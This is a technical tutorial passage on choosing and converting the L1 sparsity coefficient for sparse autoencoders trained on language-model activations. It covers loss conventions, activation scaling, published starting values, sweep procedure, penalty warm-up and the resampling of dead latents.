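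If an autoencoder was trained with neither remedy, converting it afterwards makes its latents' strengths comparable but can't undo the uneven penalties applied during training.

**Penalising the decoder's weights.** A less common remedy, which Lu and colleagues use, adds a second penalty, λ₂ times the sum of the squared decoder weights. This stops the columns from growing without limit, but it leaves the first coefficient, λ₁, without a meaning of its own. Suppose a latent adds a vector of average length *A* to the copies. With a column of length *r*, its two penalties come to λ₁*A*/*r* + λ₂*r*². The cheapest length satisfies *r*³ = λ₁*A*/(2λ₂), and at that length the total is

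$$3\left(\frac{\lambda_1^2\,\lambda_2}{4}\right)^{1/3} A^{2/3} .$$

The trade-off between sparsity and accuracy depends on λ₁ and λ₂ only through the product λ₁²λ₂, so doubling λ₁ and dividing λ₂ by four leaves it unchanged. λ₁ from such a loss can't be compared with a coefficient from either of the other two remedies, since the total penalty also grows with *A*^(2/3) instead of *A*.

### Sums and means

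Once the decoder's scale is fixed, the next thing to check is whether the squared error is a sum over the *n* entries of the activation vector or a mean. With a mean, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{mean}} \sum_i z_i .$$

Multiplying a whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. Multiplying this one by *n* gives the summed error plus *n*λ_mean times the L1 norm, so

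$$\lambda_{\text{sum}} = n\,\lambda_{\text{mean}} .$$

For a layer with 3,584 dimensions, a coefficient of 0.001 with the averaged error is equivalent to 3.584 with the summed error. The change in the overall size of the loss has little effect on Adam's updates, because Adam divides its steps by the typical size of recent gradients. It does affect gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, so a clipping limit chosen for one version of the loss may be too strict or too loose for the other.

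The formula in a paper does not always show which version of the loss its code used. Bricken and colleagues print a loss with a summed squared error, but explain just below it that they average the error over the vector's entries and sum the L1 penalty. Their activation vectors had 512 entries, so using one of their coefficients with the printed formula makes the penalty 512 times too weak.

Some losses average the penalty as well. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the mean squared error plus 0.01 times the mean strength of its 8,192 latents. If *m* is the number of latents, the equivalent coefficient for the summed error and summed penalty is λ*n*/*m*. The autoencoder has more latents than input dimensions, so its 0.01 corresponds to less than 0.01 in that form. If the penalty were a sum instead, the same 0.01 would make it 8,192 times as strong. Averaging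 the penalty also makes the effect of λ depend on the size of the autoencoder, so doubling the number of latents without changing λ halves the penalty on each unit of strength.

To convert a coefficient to the form with a summed error and a summed penalty, multiply it by the factor in this table:

| Error term | Penalty term | Multiply λ by |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | Sum of strengths | 1 |
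| Half the sum of squares | Sum of strengths | 2 |
| Mean of squares | Sum of strengths | *n* |
| Mean of squares | Mean of strengths | *n*/*m* |

Averaging both loss terms over the inputs in a batch doesn't change the meaning of the coefficient. When a paper is unclear about how it averages, the answer is usually in its code. PyTorch's built-in mean squared error averages over every entry by default, which includes the dimensions of each input as well as the batch.

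### Activation scale

The third convention concerns the data. Suppose every activation vector is multiplied by *c*. The same directions can still describe the data, with every strength multiplied by *c* too. The squared error grows by *c*² but the L1 norm grows only by *c*, so with a new coefficient λ′ the loss becomes

$$c^2\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda' c \sum_i z_i \;=\; c^2\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda'}{c}\sum_i z_i\Big) .$$

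This matches the original trade-off only if λ′ = *c*λ. In the toy case, the input (3, 1) with λ = 1 gave strengths of 2.5 and 0.5, so the penalty removed half of the weaker one. If the input is (30, 10) and λ is still 1, the strengths are 29.5 and 9.5, so the penalty removes only 5% of the weaker one. Raising λ to 10 gives 25 and 5, which are ten times the original strengths.

With a summed error, λ has the same units as the activations. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't change when the activations are scaled by *c*, so its coefficient has to be multiplied by *c*². The JumpReLU autoencoders in Gemma Scope use this kind of penalty, so their coefficients can't be converted with the L1 formula.

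The typical length of activation vectors can vary by orders of magnitude between the layers and sites of a language model, as Lieberum and colleagues report for Gemma 2. The blog post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that autoencoders trained on every layer of GPT-2 with one coefficient differed widely in L0. Layers with longer inputs also tended to have larger latent strengths, though a straight line fits the relationship poorly. At a fixed λ, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from strong and weak components alike, so strong components lose a smaller share. Shrinkage should therefore be proportionally milder where inputs are long, although the post argues the opposite.

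The usual solution is to multiply the whole dataset by one constant before training, so that its vectors have a standard typical length. Anthropic chose an average length of √*n*, which makes a typical entry roughly 1 in size. The aim was for a given λ to mean the same thing for language models of different sizes. The constant is √*n* divided by the mean norm, the average length of the original vectors, so

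$$\lambda_{\text{normalised}} = \lambda_{\text{raw}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\text{mean norm}} .$$

Lieberum and colleagues instead scaled their data to a mean squared norm of 1, which they say made the coefficient transfer more reliably between layers and sites. If all the vectors have the same length, the two scales differ by a factor of √*n*. An L1 coefficient of 5 under Anthropic's convention would then be about 0.084 under theirs for a layer with *n* = 3,584 dimensions.

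Both conventions use a single constant *c* for the whole dataset, which keeps the differences in length between tokens' activations and makes the scaling easy to reverse. To make a trained autoencoder work on the original activations, divide its encoder and decoder offsets by *c*, along with its thresholds if it is a JumpReLU autoencoder. The weights stay the same. The Gemma Scope team rescaled its autoencoders this way before releasing them. The coefficient in a rescaled autoencoder's training settings still refers to the scaled data.

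### What a single constant leaves open

Scaling fixes the typical length of the vectors but not the number of features that make them up. Suppose a vector of length √3,584, about 60, is the sum of 25 perpendicular features of equal strength. Each strength is about 12, and a λ of 5 subtracts 2.5 from it, or 21%. With 400 such features, each strength would be about 3, and the same penalty would remove 84% of it. Two layers with the same average length and the same λ can therefore have very different L0 values.

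With the choice of √*n*, the threshold λ/2 becomes a smaller share of the vector's length as *n* grows. When λ is 5, it is about 11% of the length at 512 dimensions and 4% at 3,584. A smaller share is appropriate if the number of features active at a time grows in proportion to *n*, because each feature's strength then stays about the same. If that number doesn't grow with *n*, a larger model needs a larger coefficient for the same effect.

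The average length can also be a poor summary of the data when a few vectors are very long. Suppose 99 vectors have length 10 and one has length 1,000. Their mean length is 19.9, but the square root of their mean squared length is about 100. Dividing the data by the second number instead of the first makes the same λ penalize activations about five times as strongly relative to the squared reconstruction error.

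Real language models have outliers like this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction because of a few unusually large activation values, often at particular token positions. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, everything outside that direction accounts for about 0.1% of the variance, so its typical length is about 3% of the total. If the scaling constant comes from the full variance, the effective λ for this remainder is about 32 times what it would be if the remainder had been scaled to standard length by itself.

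Leaving out the first token of each text helps in some models. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The same paper's more general solution is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the autoencoder on the remainder, and add the direction back to its output. The paper tested this mainly with TopK autoencoders and did not examine whether it helps an L1 coefficient transfer between models. Anyone who borrows a coefficient from another model can at least measure the lengths of the activation vectors with and without the dominant direction.

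A large average vector causes a similar problem. The decoder's offset can learn to reproduce that average without adding to the L1 penalty, so the latents only have to describe deviations from it. But if the scaling constant was computed before subtracting the average, it mostly reflects the average itself, which the latents don't have to describe. Stevens advises not bothering to subtract the mean, since the offset will learn it. That is sound advice for the reconstruction, but comparing coefficients still requires knowing whether the norms were measured before or after centring.

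### A worked conversion

For example, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) trained autoencoders on the differences between Gemma-2-9B's activations with and without a LoRA adapter. LoRA fine-tunes a language model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. The difference vectors have 3,584 entries. For the smallest adapter, their mean norm was 18.13 at layer 5 and 321.07 at layer 38.

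To apply the equivalent of a normalised coefficient of 5, which Anthropic gives as its default, without rescaling these data, multiply 5 by the mean norm and divide by √3,584, which is 59.87. If the loss uses an averaged error, divide again by 3,584:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean norm | 18.13 | 321.07 |
| Normalised λ | 5 | 5 |
| λ on raw data, summed error | 1.5 | 27 |
| λ on raw data, averaged error | 0.0004 | 0.0075 |

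The same penalty at layer 5 can thus have a coefficient of 5, 1.5 or 0.0004. A coefficient of 0.001 on raw data with an averaged error corresponds to a normalised λ of about 12 at layer 5 and 0.67 at layer 38. A raw coefficient tuned at layer 5 and reused at layer 38 therefore gives a penalty about 18 times weaker relative to the data.

### The same study's search for a coefficient

Prasanth K also reports a search for a suitable coefficient, partly on raw and partly on normalised data. It used layer 5 and the smallest adapter. The autoencoders had 16,384 latents, and the target was an L0 of 20 to 50. The paper calls its scaling "RMS normalisation", but its formula divides the data by the mean norm, so the average length becomes 1 and not √*n*. A coefficient from the normalised runs therefore has to be multiplied by 18.13 to give its raw equivalent. The third column below adds that conversion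 to the paper's results:

| Data | λ used | Equivalent λ on raw data | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 7,941 |
| Raw | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2,957 |
| Normalised | 0.08 | 1.5 | 42.9 |
| Normalised | 0.12 | 2.2 | 53.2 |
| Normalised | 0.15 | 2.7 | 31.4 |
| Raw | 5 | 5 | 14.5 |
| Raw | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

At the smallest coefficient, almost half of the latents were active on a typical input. Prasanth K chose a coefficient of 0.15 on normalised data for the final autoencoders. Prasanth K concluded that normalisation was critical because, without it, the error term dominates and coefficients in the standard range of 0.0001 to 0.01 are too weak to produce sparsity.

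Once all the coefficients are in the same units, the normalised runs fall between the raw runs at 0.1 and 5, and so do their L0 values. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the search on raw data skipped the range containing the target. A raw coefficient of about 2.7 might have worked as well as 0.15 did after normalisation, although scaling the data can also help the optimiser, whose step size doesn't adjust to the size of the activations. The "standard range" of 0.0001 to 0.01 probably comes from losses that average the error over dimensions. With 3,584 dimensions, it is equivalent to about 0.4 to 36 in a loss that sums the error, which includes every raw coefficient in the table that gave a sparse code.

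The table is too rough to support a finer curve. L0 rises from 42.9 to 53.2 as the normalised coefficient increases from 0.08 to 0.12, then falls to 31.4 at 0.15. A stronger penalty should lower L0, so the rise is probably due to noise or some other difference between runs. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.001 only for the run at λ = 5, which suggests that the other runs used a different one. The search runs lasted 3 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 10 for the final autoencoders, and all the results come from a single random seed.

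The reconstruction errors in the same table need converting too. The two autoencoders reproduced their inputs about equally well, although the raw run at λ = 5 has an error of 0.00729 and the chosen normalised run has an error of 0.000022. Dividing the data by 18.13 divides squared errors by about 329, and 0.00729 divided by 329 is 0.000022.

Those error values are so small that they must be averages over the entries, but the paper's loss formula sums the error. If training had also used the averaged error, a λ of 0.15 would be equivalent to 538 with a summed error. With input vectors of average length 1 and unit-norm decoder columns, a coefficient that large would switch off every latent. So either training used the summed error, as in the formula, or the decoder's columns were free to grow and weaken the penalty. The paper's description of its training mentions no constraint on the columns.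 Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that comparisons between autoencoders record how the inputs were centred and scaled and how long the decoder's columns are. Comparisons that involve an L1 coefficient must also record whether the error and the penalty are sums or means.

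## Starting values: published coefficients and the sparsity they gave

Anthropic's convention, which uses a summed squared error and scales activation vectors to an average length of √*n*, is convenient for comparing published coefficients. Few sources report enough detail to convert their coefficients to this scale, but those that do agree fairly well. At six sites in three language models, an L0 of about 50 required a coefficient between 3 and 8.

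The first nine runs in the table come from Anthropic's April 2024 update. They cover the MLP (the feed-forward part) of a one-layer model, as well as an MLP and the residual stream in a four-layer model. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma-7B autoencoders as an L1 baseline for its gated design, in which one part of the encoder determines whether a latent is active and another determines how strongly it activates.

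The other rows have gaps. The blog post *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* covers a one-layer model with GELU activations. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the tutorial for the popular training library SAELens, uses a small model trained on children's stories as its main example. A SAELens guide from Nous Research has a recipe for GPT-2 Small. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B to study how it solves spatial puzzles.

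In the convention column, "sum" and "mean" describe the squared error, and "scaled" means an average vector length of √*n*.

| Model and site | Latents | Convention | Published λ | λ on common scale | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 131,072 | Sum, scaled | 2 | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | | | 5 | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | | | 10 | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
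| Four-layer model, MLP | 131,072 | Sum, scaled | 2 | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | | | 5 | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | | | 10 | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 131,072 | Sum, scaled | 2 | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | | | 5 | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | | | 10 | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 196,608 | Mean divided by average length, raw | 0.00004 | 6.8 | 46.4 | – | 98.0% |
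| | | | 0.00009 | 15.3 | 16.0 | – | 94.5% |
| Gemma-7B, MLP output, layer 20 | 196,608 | Same | 0.00003 | 5.1 | 56.8 | – | 87.2% |
| | | | 0.00005 | 8.5 | 26.0 | – | 82.4% |
| Gemma-7B, attention, layer 20 | 196,608 | Same | 0.00003 | 7.9 | 50.3 | – | 89.5% |
| | | | 0.00005 | 13.1 | 25.1 | – | 83.0% |
| One-layer GELU model, MLP | about 65,000 and 131,000 | Mean, scaling not stated | 0.008, 0.012, 0.016 | Unknown | Graphs only | – | Graphs only |
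| One-layer TinyStories model, MLP output | 16,384 | Sum (inferred), scaled | 5 | 5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream, layer 8 | 6,144 | Sum (inferred), scaled | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selected layers | 114,688 | Not stated | 0.001 | Unknown | 219–301 | 0.0004–0.0038 | – |

### How L0 responded to λ in Anthropic's runs

Each of the nine runs trained on about 820 million activation vectors (200,000 steps of 4,096). Depending on the site, L0 fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3.8 when λ rose from 2 to 5, and by a factor of 1.9 to 3.8 when λ rose from 5 to 10. If L0 follows a power law in λ between neighbouring coefficients, the exponent is between roughly −1 and −2. Interpolating on that assumption gives an L0 of 50 at a λ of about 3.9 for the one-layer MLP, 6.4 for the four-layer MLP and 3.3 for the residual stream.

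At λ = 5 the three sites had L0 values of 38.7, 69.9 and 33.2, even though Anthropic had scaled all the data to the same standard length. A twofold difference in L0 can therefore remain after normalisation, which *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* proposes as a way to make one coefficient act consistently across layers.

Matching L0 across sites wouldn't equalise reconstruction quality. The one-layer MLP autoencoder recovered 96.4% of the loss with an L0 of 38.7, while the residual-stream autoencoder recovered 90.4% with a similar L0 of 33.2.

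The penalty acts on the L1 norm, which changed much less than L0. On the residual stream, raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced the L1 norm by a factor of 2.4, from 30.4 to 12.5, and L0 by a factor of 9.4. The average strength of an active latent rose from 0.37 to 1.44. A larger penalty shrinks every strength, so the average must have risen because many weak latents dropped out.

Weak latents also make L0 hard to reproduce, because they add to the count but contribute little to the reconstruction. In some cases at Anthropic, training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. By the exponents above, λ would have to rise by 20 to 45% to lower L0 that much. Copying a coefficient more precisely than that is of little use unless the number of latents and the length of training also match.

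### The Gemma-7B runs on the same scale

The Gemma-7B coefficients look nothing like Anthropic's because the loss divides the squared error by both the number of dimensions and the average length ℓ of the activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{n\,\ell} + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

Multiplying this loss by *n*ℓ gives a summed error and a coefficient of λ*n*ℓ on raw data. Converting that to scaled data multiplies it by √*n*/ℓ, so the average length cancels:

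$$\lambda_{\text{common}} = \lambda\, n^{3/2} .$$

The factor for converting these coefficients depends on the number of dimensions in Gemma-7B's activation vectors, not on their norm. The residual stream and the MLP outputs have 3,072 dimensions, so their factor is about 170,000. The attention autoencoders read the heads' outputs before the model mixes them. Those outputs have 4,096 dimensions in total, so the factor is about 262,000.

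Two extreme runs at layer 27 test the conversion well. Their attention autoencoders had coefficients of 0.0006 and 0.0008, which convert to 157 and 210 on the common scale. A latent comes on only if the activation vector's component along its direction exceeds λ/2, which is 79 in the first run and 105 in the second. The average vector has a length of 64, and no component can be longer than the vector. Nearly every latent should therefore have stayed off in both runs, and both had an L0 of 0.0.

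Those two empty autoencoders still "recovered" 121% and 122% of the loss. With no latents active, the decoder returns the same learned offset for every input, and replacing the activations at this site with that constant improved the language model's predictions on the evaluation text. The text came from a different dataset than the one Gemma-7B was trained on.

Loss recovered is also a poor way to compare autoencoders trained at different sites. At layer 20, the residual-stream autoencoder with λ = 0.00004 recovered 98.0% and the attention autoencoder with λ = 0.00003 recovered 89.5%. Yet the attention autoencoder raised the prediction loss far less, from 2.543 to 2.546, compared with 2.892 for the residual-stream autoencoder. The percentages differ because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 19.6, while zeroing one attention layer raises it by only 0.03.

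On the common scale, the layer 20 autoencoders reached an L0 of about 50 at coefficients of roughly 6.5 for the residual stream, 5.5 for the MLP output and 7.9 for attention. These values are a little higher than the 3.3 to 6.4 for Anthropic's small models. The two sets of runs differ in too many ways to tell whether model size is the reason.

Prasanth K's runs on LoRA differences in Gemma-2-9B fit the same pattern if training summed the error and kept the decoder columns at length one. The three normalised runs had common-scale coefficients of 4.8, 7.2 and 9.0 and L0 values between 31 and 53. The unnormalised run's λ of 5 converts to a common-scale coefficient of 16.5. Its L0 was 14.5, close to the L0 of 16.0 for Gemma-7B's residual stream at a coefficient of 15.3.

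The agreement fails when many latents die. On the residual stream at layer 20, L0 fell from 46.4 to 39.1 when the published coefficient dropped from 0.00004 to 0.00003, although a lower coefficient should raise L0. The share of latents still alive fell from 99.9% to 36%. Another run with the same coefficient but a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.00075 had an L0 of 25.2 and 3% of latents alive. At layer 27 of the residual stream, at most about 3% of latents survived at every coefficient tried, all of which were about 2 or lower on the common scale.

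The post on the one-layer GELU model also found that runs with lower learning rates settled at a higher L0 without recovering more of the loss, although the author stopped them early and wasn't confident in the result. A published λ is more useful when it is reported with the learning rate and the share of live latents.

### Coefficients that don't convert cleanly

*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* used coefficients of 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016 with the error averaged over the input dimensions. The GELU model's MLP has 2,048 neurons, so these are equivalent to about 16, 25 and 33 when the error is summed instead. These values would carry over unchanged to Anthropic's scale only if the activation vectors had an average length of about 45, the square root of 2,048.

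The author ranks the number of latents as the most important choice in training, ahead of the learning rate, because wider autoencoders recovered more of the loss at a given L0. Bricken and colleagues had plotted the same relationship, with each line joining autoencoders of different sizes trained with the same coefficient. A coefficient taken from a 131,000-latent autoencoder will probably give a different L0 and worse reconstruction in one with 4,000 latents. Most of the GELU runs used only about 245 million activation vectors, although L0 and loss recovered had generally levelled off by then.

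Decode Research's main SAELens example follows Anthropic's recipe closely, with λ = 5, a learning rate of 0.00005 and activations scaled to an average length of √*n*. The tutorial doesn't say whether the error is summed or averaged, but it must be summed. The activations have 1,024 dimensions, so with an averaged error, λ = 5 would be equivalent to 5,120 on the common scale. A latent would then need a component of 2,560 to fire, and none would, because the activation vectors have an average length of only 32.

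The same tutorial has a shorter L1 example further down, with a coefficient of 5 and no line about normalisation. Copying it unchanged could give a very different penalty.

Nous Research's recipe for GPT-2 Small uses the same library and the same scaling with λ = 0.00008, which is 62,500 times weaker than Decode Research's 5. If the library sums the error, the penalty removes 0.00004 from each strength in vectors of average length 28, which is close to no penalty. The number would make more sense in a loss like Gemma-7B's, where 768 dimensions would turn it into 1.7 on the common scale. It may be left over from a version of the library that divided the error in a similar way. The guide gives no L0 for the recipe, and a short trial run would be wise before relying on it.

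For autoencoders already on Hugging Face, the configuration file saved with the weights is a better source than other people's recipes. SAELens records the training settings there, including the coefficient and the normalisation setting. The L0 still has to come from a measurement or the release's documentation.

**Qwen2.5-7B.** An and colleagues chose λ = 0.001 from a sweep over 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005. They don't say whether they summed or averaged the error, or whether they scaled the activations. Even with scaled activations, their λ could be equivalent to either 0.001 or 3.6 for a summed error, depending on whether they summed or averaged. They used SAELens, which suggests a summed error if the version was recent. But a coefficient of 0.001 with a summed error seems too weak to give an L0 of 219 to 301 out of 114,688 latents, so the run probably used a different loss.

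Each autoencoder also trained on only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, roughly two thousand times fewer than in Anthropic's runs, in 300 to 400 batches. The learning rate was supposed to rise to its full value over 1,000 steps. If the batch count and the number of warmup steps are both right, training ended before the learning rate reached half its intended value.

The reported 99.6 to 99.96% of variance explained is weak evidence that 0.001 was a good choice of coefficient. If the data include the outlier tokens, the dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B's middle layers can account for about that much of the variance on its own.

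In the study, the same model and coefficient gave an L0 of 288 to 301 on English puzzles, 268 to 277 on Chinese ones and 219 to 227 on Arabic ones. The English puzzles activated about a third more latents than the Arabic ones, so a coefficient tuned to reach a target L0 on one kind of text may miss it on another.

### Similar numbers that belong to other penalties

Some published coefficients multiply the number of active latents (an L0 penalty) instead of the sum of their activation strengths (an L1 penalty). Decode Research uses 5 in both its L1 and JumpReLU examples, but the JumpReLU coefficient applies to an L0 penalty. The tutorial now calls the L1 design a "legacy architecture" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for better performance.

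*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which released autoencoders for Qwen3 models, also gives a coefficient that is easy to mistake for an L1 coefficient. The paper first describes a standard L1 loss, but the released autoencoders are JumpReLU with a coefficient of 1.0 on the L0 penalty. That 1.0 has no L1 equivalent, and it doesn't determine the sparsity by itself because training also targeted a set L0, such as 80 or 160.

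Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), a benchmark and collection of autoencoders, labels its L1 autoencoders by their sparsity. These autoencoders follow Anthropic's April 2024 design and come in six levels of L0, from about 20 to about 640, for one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Someone who needs an L1 autoencoder of known sparsity on one of these layers can download it instead of choosing λ and training one. If the exponents from Anthropic's runs hold, covering this 32-fold range of L0 requires varying λ by a factor of between six and nearly forty.

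### Where to start

For an L0 of about 50, a reasonable first range for the coefficient is 3 to 8 on the common scale, starting at 5. The next table gives the same range in other conventions, for decoder columns of length one. ℓ is again the average length of the raw activation vectors.

| Convention | Starting range | With 768 dimensions | With 3,584 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed error, average length √*n* | 3 to 8 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 8 |
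| Summed error, mean squared length 1 | 3/√*n* to 8/√*n* | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Summed error, raw data | 3ℓ/√*n* to 8ℓ/√*n* | 0.11ℓ to 0.29ℓ | 0.05ℓ to 0.13ℓ |
| Averaged error, average length √*n* | 3/*n* to 8/*n* | 0.004 to 0.010 | 0.0008 to 0.0022 |
| Averaged error, raw data | 3ℓ/*n*^1.5 to 8ℓ/*n*^1.5 | 0.00014ℓ to 0.00038ℓ | 0.000014ℓ to 0.000037ℓ |
| Averaged error divided by ℓ, raw data | 3/*n*^1.5 to 8/*n*^1.5 | 0.00014 to 0.00038 | 0.000014 to 0.000037 |

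The row for a mean squared length of 1 assumes that the vectors have similar lengths. If the code also averages the penalty over latents, the coefficient has to be multiplied by the number of latents.

The published runs suggest a λ of roughly 10 to 20 on the common scale for a much sparser code, with an L0 of 10 to 20. At λ = 2, Anthropic's three sites gave L0 values from 82 to 264. A λ above 2√*n*, which is about 55 for 768 dimensions and 120 for 3,584, switches off every latent on a vector of average length, so it is either a mistake or a change of convention.

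The range should be accurate to within a factor of two or three for a residual stream, MLP or attention layer, if the autoencoder has roughly 100,000 latents and trains on around a billion activation vectors. It is based on six sites, all of which meet those conditions. Three are in very small models, and the other three are at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, chosen from runs in which most latents survived. The range is an extrapolation for a narrow autoencoder or a short run.

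Outliers inflate the average length used for scaling, which can push the right coefficient below the range. Computing that average without them, or starting nearer 1, is then safer.

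## Running the sweep and reaching a target sparsity

Published runs give only a rough starting range for λ. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses the usual coefficient of 5 on Claude 3 Sonnet and reports only that fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Reaching a particular L0 requires training several autoencoders with different coefficients and measuring the L0 of each.

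### The sweep

1. Fix the conventions for the loss, the scale of the data and the decoder's columns, along with the number of latents, the batch size, the learning rate and the warm-up. Only λ may differ between runs.
2. Train one short run at each point of a grid with roughly equal ratios between neighbours, such as λ = 2, 3.2, 5, 8 and 12.5 on the common scale.
3. Measure each run's L0, reconstruction error and share of live latents on the same held-out text.
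4. Plot L0 against λ with both axes logarithmic, leaving out runs in which most latents died.
5. Interpolate between the two nearest runs to find the λ for the wanted L0.
6. Train in full with that λ and measure L0 again.

The logarithmic axes matter because L0 falls roughly as a power of λ. If two neighbouring runs have coefficients λ₁ < λ₂ and sparsities L₁ > L₂, the exponent between them and the coefficient for a target L* are

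$$p = \frac{\ln(L_1/L_2)}{\ln(\lambda_2/\lambda_1)}, \qquad \lambda^* = \lambda_1\left(\frac{L_1}{L^*}\right)^{1/p} .$$

Suppose the target is an L0 of 20 on the residual stream of Anthropic's four-layer model, where λ = 5 gave 33.2 and λ = 10 gave 8.7. The power-law exponent is 1.93, and the formula gives λ = 6.5. Linear interpolation would give λ = 7.7, which corresponds to an L0 of about 14 under the same power law.

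The power law is only a local approximation. Anthropic's runs allow a check, because the results at λ = 2 and λ = 10 can be used to predict the result at λ = 5:

| Site | Predicted L0 at λ = 5 | Measured L0 |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 22.8 | 33.2 |

Two predictions are within 4%, but the third is 31% too low. A fivefold gap between runs is therefore too wide to rely on, so the grid above increases by a factor of about 1.6 at each step.

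A trial run can end once L0 stops drifting. In the one-layer GELU model, L0 had mostly settled by about 245 million activation vectors, or 60,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096. Five trials of that length take one and a half times as many steps as Anthropic's default full run of 200,000. Narrower autoencoders would take less compute, but their L0 at a given λ can differ from that of the full-width one. A better way to reduce the work is to generate the language model's activations once and reuse them for every λ. Decode Research includes a tool for this in SAELens and warns about disk space. A cache of 245 million vectors, each with 768 four-byte entries, takes about 750 gigabytes.

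The full run will probably miss the target L0, and the slope from the sweep gives the correction to λ. If λ = 6.5 produces an L0 of 15 when the target was 20, multiplying λ by (15/20)^(1/1.93) gives 5.6 for the next run.

### Warming up the penalty

Applying the full penalty from the first step can kill latents that would have become useful. The decoder's directions start out random, and on data scaled to an average length of √*n*, the component of an activation vector along a random direction is typically about 1 in size. The penalty pushes a latent towards zero whenever its component is smaller than λ/2, which is 2.5 when λ = 5. If the components follow a bell curve and each latent is considered on its own, this happens on about 99% of the inputs on which a new latent fires when λ = 5, and about 20% when λ = 0.5.

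A latent that the penalty weakens on nearly every input soon stops firing and can't recover. In February 2024 Anthropic gave this explanation for the cluster of latents that fired on about one token in ten million. In a replication by the researcher Neel Nanda, these latents had decoder directions indistinguishable from random ones, as expected if they had never come to represent anything. The penalty tends to kill latents too early, which Anthropic called "a constant struggle" in training.

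Warm-up raises λ from zero in a straight line, so the latents have time to move towards useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength. At training step *t*, with a warm-up of *T* steps, the coefficient is

$$\lambda_t = \lambda \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{t}{T}\right).$$

Published schedules differ a lot in the share of training they give to this:

| Recipe | Warm-up | Steps | Activation vectors seen | Dead latents |
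|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | First 5% | 10,000 of 200,000 | 41 million | Under 1% |
| Decode Research's L1 example | First 5% | 1,500 of 30,000 | 6 million | – |
| SynthSAEBench's L1 autoencoders | First third | 65,000 of 195,000 | 67 million | "No problems" |

The third row comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who trained on synthetic data with 4,096 latents. They found that dead latents were not a problem for L1 autoencoders as long as they warmed up the coefficient linearly. Anthropic counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million samples.

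Of the two recipes with results, one uses a third of training for warm-up and the other uses 5%. The first share is almost seven times as large, but it covers only 1.6 times as many activation vectors. Neither team compared different warm-up lengths with everything else fixed, so there is no evidence that a third works better than 5%.

A warm-up set as a percentage of training is shorter in a sweep trial than in the full run. For example, 5% of a 60,000-step trial is 3,000 steps, while 5% of the full run is 10,000. Using the same number of warm-up steps in both gives the latents equal time to learn their directions. In January 2025, Anthropic trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a different penalty and warmed it up over all of training. That schedule would suit an L1 sweep poorly because λ would reach its nominal value only at the last step.

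Warm-up also makes the autoencoder approach its final L0 from above, and some evidence suggests this is safer than approaching from below. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on synthetic data in which 11 of 50 features were active on average. They moved the autoencoder's L0 gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and held it there for 5,000 more. The autoencoder learned the correct features when L0 started at 20, but when it started at 2, many features were still wrong at the end, apparently because the mixed directions learned early were a local minimum. An L1 autoencoder might behave differently, but the experiment is a reason not to let λ overshoot and then come back down.

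### Reviving dead latents

Before Anthropic adopted warm-up, it used two other remedies. The older one is resampling, which gives dead latents a new start in places where the autoencoder performs badly. Bricken and colleagues did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run:

1. Find the latents that haven't fired in the past 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on 819,200 random inputs.
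3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that input to length one and use it as the latent's decoder direction.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder weights, at a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set the offset to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for every weight and offset that changed.

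The small encoder weights make the revived latent fire only weakly at first, so it disturbs the rest of the autoencoder less. Resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents that were probably interpretable. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged when the team resampled too often.

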